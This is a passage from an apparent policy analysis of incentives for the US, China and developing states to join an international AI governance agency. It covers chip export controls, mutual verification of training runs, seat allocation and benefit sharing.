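China can still sell its AI products abroad, and certification would threaten that access. Certification might also be easier for Beijing to accept. China would regulate its own laboratories, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn their secrets, and Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI. But they expect exporters to apply other criteria too, so China could meet every certification standard and still not get chips.

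### Whether sponsors can keep outsiders out

All three designs depend on the sponsors controlling something outsiders want and on their allies continuing to withhold it. The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could at first look much like CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno think Washington should not revive CoCom.

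CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from acquiring a lot of Western technology. By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand agents working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade. The Soviet Union still stayed behind, largely because its planned economy was bad at using what it obtained. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies are much better at using such technology. They also cite reports that $1 billion in Nvidia chips were smuggled into China after Trump returned to office.

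Defenders reply that imperfect controls can still be worth having. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) argues that they can delay China and raise its costs. It also denies that the controls created China's chip industry, which Beijing has subsidised heavily since 2014. Some of Lind and Mastanduno's own evidence supports the defenders. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. More recently, an AI expert estimated that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weakened H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. McGuire called the loopholes that existed in spring 2026 a policy choice, and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres has since narrowed one of them.

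This is a better case for using controls to slow China than for using them to recruit it. A delay of a year or two could matter a great deal in a race. But a government that can get by on smuggled and second-rate chips may prefer the disadvantages of staying outside the agency to accepting inspections.

Chatham House has a more basic doubt about whether chips will remain the bottleneck. DeepSeek built a competitive model through better memory management and synthetic data (training material generated by software) rather than access to the most advanced chips. Smaller models are becoming more useful, and a country may gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from owning the best model. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but expects developers to get around any single point of control.

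Defenders can answer that better algorithms also help whoever has more chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes that DeepSeek itself has reported struggling to improve its models for lack of compute. McGuire adds that serving a leading model to customers, like training one, takes rapidly growing amounts of compute. These are good answers for a country that wants to compete at the frontier, but weaker for one that only needs a decent model, because it can download one without joining the club. Belfield concedes that the case for the Secure Chips Agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved so much that compute no longer drove progress. O'Keefe likewise concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and did not join.

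Chatham House would add layers of control, including restrictions on what users can ask of powerful models and identity checks on people who access them through the cloud. A club could withhold access at each layer, and outsiders would find it harder to evade them all. But each extra layer gives members more rules to agree on, and CoCom's members struggled to agree even on a list of goods.

That list tended to grow. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers sold in ordinary shops. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the growth partly to foreign crises and to politicians who wanted to look tough, and they see it happening again. In 2023 Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace companies after a spy balloon crossed the United States, and that October it extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries. If an AI club's controls expanded in the same way, a state could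 meet every safety standard and still lose access to chips because of an unrelated dispute.

Belfield proposes keeping the list of controlled chips very short. He estimates that the chips that matter made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The Biden administration also promised a short list, and a former official told Lind and Mastanduno of fighting every day to stop it from growing.

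Securing allies' cooperation may be the biggest difficulty. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments were furious and told the companies to carry on. Trade with the Soviet bloc was then at most a tenth of the allies' total, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to restrict chip technology only "under significant duress". Chatham House adds that Washington's reversals make it hard for allies to plan, and that one result is the growth of national AI projects.

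Washington has ways to make allies follow its chip controls. Nearly every chip depends on some American tools or design software, so American law can reach foreign companies even when their governments object. But companies can remove American parts from their products to escape the controls. Similar restrictions on satellites helped cut American firms' share of the world market from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes combining stricter enforcement with investment and access to useful AI applications, so that partners have more to gain by staying. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is one attempt to organise these partners.

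O'Keefe hopes a formal organisation would help, because its procedures could restrain the most powerful members. Lind and Mastanduno expect it to make matters worse, because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might decline to join. They would rather keep the list short and the cooperation informal. That might hold the suppliers together, but it would make exclusion a weaker incentive, because outsiders need clear public rules to know what they must do to join.

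## The case for offering rivals mutual checks and a share in rule-making

The United States and China could each let the other check that it is keeping its promises, and offer the other a share of the power to make the rules. On one view, these offers matter more to a capable rival than goods do, and China could not recruit the United States with chips in any case. A government that can build frontier AI has two good reasons to stay out of an agency, and more chips would not remove either of them: the other side might cheat, and the agency might end up serving its competitor.

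Scher and colleagues come close to this view in their draft treaty of November 2025. Other countries might get benefits for joining, but the treaty offers the United States and China assurance and control. They would govern it together, and it would support each country's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance.

China's public language suggests that it cares about status. In May a foreign ministry spokesperson called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That could be diplomatic routine, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar attitude in earlier talks, which China seemed to treat as one pillar of a stable relationship, much like past climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing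 risk. Participation alone gives a government that wants recognition as an equal some of what it wants.

### Why checks can be a benefit

The earlier inequality counted inspections as part of C, the burden of joining, but inspections of the other side belong in V, the value of the regime. A limit on a rival's AI is worth little to a government that can't tell whether the rival is obeying it. Because that government has to allow for the worst, it may rush its own training runs or cut its safety tests short to stay ahead of a rival breakthrough that hasn't happened.

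Verification reciprocity means that each side accepts checks equivalent to those it may make on the other. Both sides get information, and neither is singled out as a suspect.

Checks could be worth having even without limits on AI development. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a jointly governed secretariat monitor it. Laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. The secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. Both countries could keep building more capable AI without taking each other by surprise.

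Daley thinks this would appeal to both sides only if they expect that development will continue and that a small lead won't become a lasting monopoly, and if they think an emergency scramble to catch up would do them more harm than secrecy could do them good. If being first brought a permanent advantage, the leading country would refuse, because a warning would help its rival at its expense. Daley also wants monitoring during training, because evidence of a forbidden training run is not much use once the developer has finished the model and copied it.

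### What checks give away

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington was asking for seven. The Americans wanted inspections because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things as well, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

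Daley summarises a general explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. An inspector who sees enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see weaknesses that the inspector's government could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other remote methods aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

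An invented example shows how this can prevent an agreement. Suppose a limit on AI is worth 10 to a state that is certain its rival is obeying the limit, and proportionately less as its confidence falls. The state loses 4 by obeying the limit itself, and staying out is worth 0. If the two sides only exchange reports, the state is 30% confident and reveals no secrets, so joining is worth 3 − 4 = −1. Narrow checks raise its confidence to 70% but reveal secrets worth 1, so joining is worth 7 − 4 − 1 = 2. Full access raises its confidence to 95% but reveals secrets worth 7, so joining is worth 9.5 − 4 − 7 = −1.5. The state accepts only the narrow checks, and would refuse even those if they revealed secrets worth more than 3. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that for most weapons there has been no acceptable middle level of checking.

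The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else, so a satellite can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two. A big data centre is easy to find, but it may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector who asks about its chips, wiring and workload could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

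Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, they might reveal when its next model is due, and the other side could store them for a more capable AI to analyse later. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of such leaks makes a state share less, and the other side then becomes less sure and asks for more. Domestic opponents of the deal can use any remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as opponents of a complete nuclear test ban did when they argued that someone might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern.

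Daley's remedy is to design checks that establish a single fact and let the inspected state confirm that no other information got out. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles took a similar approach. Each country stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's rocket factories, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. They could check what left the factory without touring the production lines. Inspectors at a gate could miss a trained model, however, because it can be sent out over a cable. Daley calls it conjecture whether AI monitoring could keep its secrets from a determined government.

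*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also notes that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. China could show inspectors what a declared data centre had been used for, but it could hardly prove that it had no undeclared ones.

### Three approaches to checking AI

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find checks that the United States and China might both accept. Written by a group of Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, it starts by turning broad goals into claims specific enough to check. For example, "models should be safe" is too vague, but an inspector could check whether a particular model passed a particular test before release. The paper then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification,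 which it treats as complementary. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements. Other work gives a rough idea of how ready each approach is.

*Oversight-based verification* relies on people and institutions, such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers. It is the closest to being ready because it needs little new technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI safety. But these depend on self-reporting by developers, which the board does not consider a substitute for outside checks.

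China also has experience with foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside two national regulators. The essay considers this a useful precedent even though those regulators sit inside Party-led ministries. For AI, it is less clear whom inspectors would work with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject and finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Oversight probably also reveals the most information, because inspectors retain what they learn.

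*Proof-based verification* uses cryptography to let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. Amodo's examples, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, include proving that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The approach has support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or training data.

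Proving that something happened is easier than proving everything an AI treaty would need. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but these were simpler than monitoring all of a country's training runs when its government is hostile. Amodo, which builds these tools and would benefit from their adoption, writes that some schemes also need taps on data-centre networks, power monitors or ways of proving that a computer has erased its memory. A proof is useful only if it covers the right computer, so this approach depends partly on the surrounding hardware.

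*Infrastructure-based verification* builds the checks into chips and data centres. In one scheme described in the Oxford report, governments would install simple, single-purpose checking devices in data centres and set up a separate data centre that both sides had verified. This shared centre could analyse sensitive records from each country and release only the verdict. According to the report, serious investment could make many AI agreements verifiable in this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six approaches, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but finds that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been stress-tested. Infrastructure is therefore the least ready of the three kinds of verification, though a list of chips and a meter on the power supply could come much sooner than a shared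 data centre.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification in a way both trust, because a government will suspect a hidden back door in any device its rival designed alone. Nuclear verification offers a precedent for starting before a treaty exists, since an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

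### What a seat is worth

A share in rule-making brings practical benefits as well as prestige. A state that helps set the threshold for inspections can keep its own laboratories below it. Shaping technical standards can also be profitable. As the Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains, a company whose patented technology becomes the global standard gets a head start and can collect royalties, and its country benefits too. A seat guaranteed in a founding charter is also harder to take back than a chip licence, so a state that distrusts the sponsor might value the seat more.

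Existing institutions guarantee such a seat in different ways. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member in each region not represented among the ten. The agency's full membership elects another 22, for a board of 35. The leading nuclear states therefore keep their seats without having to win an election, though none has a veto. Politics can still influence the choice. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which was more advanced but had apartheid.

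The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets global rules for air travel, makes its leading members stand for election to its council. Every three years, its assembly elects 36 states to the council in three groups. The first is for states of chief importance in air transport, the second for those that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control, and the third for states that ensure every major region is represented. Russia ran in the first group in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and lost its seat.

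The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the council should start small because the agreement must be able to change quickly, and because no AI agreement can do without these two countries.

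| | What a capable rival gets | What it costs other states |
|---|---|---|
| Board like the IAEA's | A secure seat for as long as it stays near the front, but no veto | Some of the seats, and a rule that rewards states for advanced AI |
| Council like ICAO's | A category meant for leading states, but it must win enough votes | Little, since they can vote it out |
| Two-state executive council (Scher and colleagues) | Equal control with its main competitor and probably a veto | A say over limits they would have to obey, unless the council admits them |

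An ICAO-style council would be the easiest for other countries to accept and the least attractive to China or the United States, because either could lose its seat in the middle of a dispute. The IAEA formula avoids this, but it ties influence to the capability the agency is supposed to limit, so a government that wanted a seat would have one more reason to build a frontier model. An AI agency could reduce this problem by reserving seats for the countries leading in AI on a fixed date, though that would invite the same complaint of unfairness as the NPT, which recognised only five nuclear-weapon states.

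The two-state council is the strongest offer to a rival, but it also disadvantages other states the most. The veto is also a problem when one of the two breaks the rules, because neither is likely to vote that it has cheated. The draft partly addresses this by letting each verify the other's compliance for itself, so that it could still detect violations if a vote were blocked. But other members would then have to rely on the claims of two rivals with strong reasons to accuse each other.

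China can also get a voice through the AI organisation it leads, so it does not have to wait for any of these seats.

### What three summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed on something about AI each time. These agreements give some idea of how much two rivals will cooperate without any transfer of chips.

After the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to the Asia Society, Washington issued no parallel statement.

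On 20 September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks. Beijing had not replied by the next day but agreed to a version of the proposal within the week. Both governments confirmed the new channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

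The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what the two sides would have to tell each other. The White House said both countries would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's English-language account of their next meeting still called the technology artificial intelligence.

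That meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Trump said afterwards that the two leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

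China agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, a military pledge without getting any relief from chip controls. This suggests that Beijing will cooperate on some safety measures without such relief, although the *People's Daily* commentary in June seemed to indicate that it would make relief a condition for any cooperation. China may still have asked for something in return. The two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods at the same meetings, and Xi may have seen AI as part of a wider improvement in relations that was worth making concessions for.

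The commitments were also modest, since none of them requires either country to open a data centre to inspectors or stop a training run. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge would also be exceptionally hard to verify. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles. Rivals can evidently agree without payment to things that demand little of them. The summits do not show whether mutual checks and a seat on a council would be enough to win China's consent to inspections or a limit on training.

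### Keeping chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), commentators at the American think tank Brookings, want to keep the talks this modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they call for technical experts from both governments to meet often and compare methods, much as Singer proposes. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-weight releases. They specifically reject the kind of trade that Mallaby favours.

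MacCarthy and Schonander call their approach "parallel," a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure wise, whatever the other did. Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that neither Biden nor Xi made his restraint depend on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Limits on releasing models might come up later, after the two sides had built some trust.

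Parallel steps work for measures that are worth taking alone. Testing a model for help with biological weapons protects the country that does it, even if no other country does the same. Delaying a training run is different, because a country that delays alone may fall behind. A government would accept a delay only if it believed its rival was accepting one too, so the two would need mutual checks. Parallel steps could build the trust and technical contacts for such an agreement, but they can't replace it. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, think any global forum that grows out of the talks should stay strictly non-regulatory.

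Many people in China suspect that safety talks are meant to contain the country, which is a good reason for caution. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls further. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure on open-weight models as containment too. Nearly all of China's models are open, and the country relies on them to spread its technology at home and abroad.

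American policy gives these suspicions some support. McGuire has openly proposed combining tighter chip controls with a safety agreement that constrains Chinese AI. Leaving chips off the agenda doesn't change what the Commerce Department does during the talks. Checks on American laboratories as well as Chinese ones would make containment a less convincing explanation, but equivalent checks can still have unequal effects. If China gave monitors a full list of its advanced chips, Washington would learn how many had been smuggled in and perhaps how. China would learn nothing comparable from an American list, because American companies can buy the chips legally. Before agreeing to such a list, China would probably want a promise that nobody would use it to enforce export controls, and Washington would find that promise hard to make.

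### What could bring in the United States

Xi asked for safeguards in both September and November while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Any founder of an AI agency would therefore have to persuade Washington to join.

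The United States objects partly to the institution itself. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme of control". The US has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı has "globalist" instead of "robust" in its report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*. The difference matters because someone who opposes only globalist regulation might still accept a deal between two governments.

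A seat on a board like the IAEA's would therefore be a poor offer to this administration. The United States would qualify for one, but other members could outvote it. A two-state council is closer to the direct talks with Beijing that Washington already accepts. It would be easier still to begin with a joint commission that ran the incident channel and had no authority over companies. The Asia Society expects something similar, a flexible set of technical channels under political supervision that would take at least one or two years to build. Other states could join later, though a body that starts with no powers may never gain any.

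Checks might attract Washington more than votes would. Bessent said in September that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. American officials planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents at the talks, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. China could offer some of this without giving up much. It could give notice before its companies released powerful open-weight models, share the results of safety tests and help trace attacks that used Chinese models. All of this would be useful to the United States however large its lead was.

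Agreement on advance notice of training runs is harder to reach. Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that believes this will not want to tell its rival what it is about to train. By Daley's reasoning, Washington would become more interested if it stopped expecting the lead to last. Estimates that China is only a few months behind give it reason to be more interested, unless the administration thinks even those months could be decisive.

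Inspections in China would show, among other things, how short of computing power its laboratories are, which American officials already try to estimate, while inspections in the United States could show how the world's leading laboratories work. The United States would therefore probably lose more under the same rules, and a Chinese sponsor might have to accept broader access at home than it asked for abroad.

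The nuclear precedent suggests another concession. The NPT does not oblige the United States to accept IAEA inspections, but Washington volunteered for them on terms that let it exclude any site of direct importance to national security. Similar terms would make AI inspections much easier for Washington to accept. But American intelligence agencies may use the same data centres as everyone else, so a national security exemption could cover the machines that China most wanted to check.

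## The case for offering developing states compute, models, money and training

Most countries have no frontier laboratory to inspect and little chance of a seat reserved for the leading AI powers. They lack the technology. At a UN conference in Geneva in July 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put AI use at 27% in the Global North and 15% in the Global South and said the gap was growing, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Computing power is spread much less evenly. A handful of countries, mostly rich ones, host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centres, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some gaps are more basic. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of the world's people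 have no reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Supporters of sharing would give developing states some mix of compute, AI models, money and training. They have different reasons for this, and the reason affects what a sponsor can ask for in return.

### Three reasons for sharing

Dennis and colleagues group the reasons under economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics, which includes winning other states' cooperation on AI safety.

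The argument from growth is that AI could make farms, clinics and government offices in poor countries more productive, but may help rich countries more, or sooner. It could leave some poor countries worse off, because many compete by offering cheap labour, and that advantage shrinks if machines can do the work for less. Markets may solve part of the problem, since software spreads easily and the price of using AI keeps falling. Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate sharing could therefore be redundant.

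People who argue from self-determination want more than cheap access. They argue that a country needs to be able to build, adapt and regulate AI for itself, and to take part in writing the international rules. Otherwise it could run its schools and tax office on foreign AI and have no influence over which languages the AI handled well, or whether it would be available next year. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

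A government that supports sharing these resources for geopolitical reasons wants something in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems for people the market neglects. States could get membership and safe technology in exchange for agreeing to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a similar trade. The United States would give allies monitored access to its best private models, and in return the allies would work to stop the spread of weaponised AI at home.

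Growth and self-determination are arguments about fairness, so they apply to a country whether or not it signs an agreement. A rural clinic gains just as much from a diagnostic tool if its government has refused inspections. But a sponsor seeking cooperation has a reason to withhold the tool until the government signs. It would also offer more to countries with spare electricity for data centres or a supply of critical minerals, whereas a sponsor guided by fairness would give the most to the poorest countries.

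Developing states may resent such offers. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict trade in a technology that another state would have got through the market anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for that state's signature. Generous offers can also turn coercive later, once a country's public services rely on a foreign model and its supplier threatens to withdraw it. Some offers come with conditions that defeat their purpose. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism was meant to bring green technology to poorer countries, but many transfers came with intellectual property clauses that made the technology hard to adapt to local needs.

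Help given to every state also creates a problem for the sponsor, because it gives no state a reason to join. In the earlier inequality, such help adds as much to O, the value of staying out, as to the value of joining. The developing state in the invented example was offered 2 for joining, and staying out was worth 1.5. If the sponsor gave half of its offer to everyone, only 1 would depend on joining, and the state would stay out even if it trusted the sponsor completely. A sponsor could guarantee all countries a basic minimum and reserve the rest for members, but sharing more fairly would leave it less to bargain with.

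Belfield points to a kind of exchange that developing states might find less insulting. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement, countries that supply genetic resources get a share of the benefits. Belfield reasons that misuse of AI in a poor country could threaten rich ones, as a biosafety failure could. If so, a developing state that regulates AI well provides a service to rich countries, which would be paying for their own protection.

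### What developing states have asked for

The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks at the UN together with China. In May 2026 it asked for better access to data, computing resources and foundation models on "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" terms. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also called for technology transfer, predictable funding and an examination of measures that restrict the flow of technology. That last request matches China's complaint about American chip controls, so it is hard to know how much the other countries care about it.

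Two months later, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. There the G77 asked for capacity-building to be a permanent part of international cooperation, and to go beyond isolated training courses by strengthening universities, research centres and regulators. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed the need to build "capacity, not access alone" among the points on which views were converging, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

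The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, made firmer demands in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It called for mandatory technology transfer, a global fund for AI infrastructure, and open-source AI to keep countries from being locked in to one company's products. It also wanted developing countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource and share in the profits from its use. According to CADE, a group of civil-society networks proposed a "CERN for AI", which would have a central hub like the European physics laboratory. The hub would link research centres and give developing countries public computing power.

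The latest request came from an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

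Developing states clearly want compute, models, money and training, but it is less clear that they would accept inspections or limits on AI in return. They offer neither in these requests, and the G77 and the South Centre both call AI a development issue "first and foremost". Some of their requests would also conflict with an AI agency of the kind discussed so far. Non-discriminatory access would leave few benefits to reserve for members. The G77 wants full respect for national sovereignty, and the South Centre wants compatible rules instead of uniform ones.

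But developing states don't reject regulation. The G77 said in May that voluntary approaches were not enough to deal with systemic risks, and in July that safety principles must come with concrete support so that all countries can carry them out. Help with compliance may be the easiest benefit for an agency to link to membership, because these states already connect safety principles with support.

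The United States has the most to give developing states, but it has kept its distance from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was alone in opposing multilateral governance of AI at a Security Council debate that September, and it then stayed away from the Dialogue's launch.

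### Comparing the offers

Each of the four offers comes in several forms, and they differ in how much a country needs before it can use them.

| Offer | What the state could do with it | What it must already have | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compute:* donated chips | Run any model at home and train small ones | Steady power, cooling and engineers | Suppliers of spare parts and newer chips |
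| *Compute:* regional data centre | Share a larger machine than it could afford alone | Fast connections and a neighbour able to host | The host country and the rules for sharing time |
| *Compute:* cloud credits | Start work almost at once | Internet access and staff who know the service | The provider, which can end access |
| *Models:* hosted access | Use the most capable models on offer | Internet access, devices and money for fees | The owner's prices and policies |
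| *Models:* open-weight | Run and modify a model privately | Compute and engineers | Foreign developers, for newer models |
| *Models:* locally adapted | Serve local languages and needs | Local data, skilled staff and some compute | The developer of the original model |
| *Money:* grants | Pay for whatever the donor agrees to | Officials who can plan and account for spending | The donor's next budget |
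| *Money:* loans | Build things that can earn their cost back | Good credit and a likely source of income | The lender, and often its country's companies |
| *Money:* share of AI profits | Spend on anything, including needs unrelated to AI | A trusted way to distribute money | The profits and the rules for dividing them |
| *Training:* courses | Use and adjust existing tools | Teachers, devices and basic schooling | The course provider's tools |
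| *Training:* research posts | Develop its own methods and keep its experts | Universities and access to compute | Whoever pays the salaries |
| *Training:* help building regulators | Test AI products and enforce rules | A legal mandate and permanent staff | Foreign experts at first, and access to the models |

Few of these resources are of much use alone. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use to a country without people who can program them, and training data is of limited use without chips. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. The report also recommends a national strategy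 and an AI centre to manage shared resources.

### Compute

Donated chips give a state the most control, because nobody abroad can easily switch them off, but they are also the easiest form of aid to waste. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need up to 0.7 megawatts, day and night, not counting cooling or other equipment. Countries in the UN's lowest tier have unstable energy supplies and unreliable connections, and a cluster that stops with every power cut is a poor substitute for a reliable one abroad. The recipient also has to go back to the same suppliers once the chips are out of date.

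A regional data centre solves part of the problem, since only the host needs a large, reliable power supply. The other members need good network connections and an agreement on how to divide computing time. They would depend less on a distant company but more on a neighbour, which some might consider worse. But a group of countries can bargain better with chip suppliers than one small country can. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes early versions of such coalitions. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative to build "AI factories" develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies, which protects customers from higher bills when the dollar rises.

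Cloud credits are the quickest form of compute to deliver because they need no construction. A university can spend them on rented hardware, which suits researchers who want to build something new. It can also spend them on a platform with ready-made tools, which is easier for beginners but ties their work more closely to one provider. Dennis and colleagues like the flexibility of credits because a donor can increase them as a project grows. But a donor can cut them off just as easily, so a university can lose them faster than other forms of compute. For the two lowest tiers, the UN report suggests combining a small amount of local compute with cloud services, paid for by aid, philanthropy or domestic revenue. The local machines would keep essential services running if the cloud provider left.

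Sponsors tend to rank these options in the reverse order, because they are reassured by the same feature of cloud credits that worries recipients. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions a broader objection to handing out hardware, which is that spreading compute to many states would make it harder to coordinate its responsible use.

### Models

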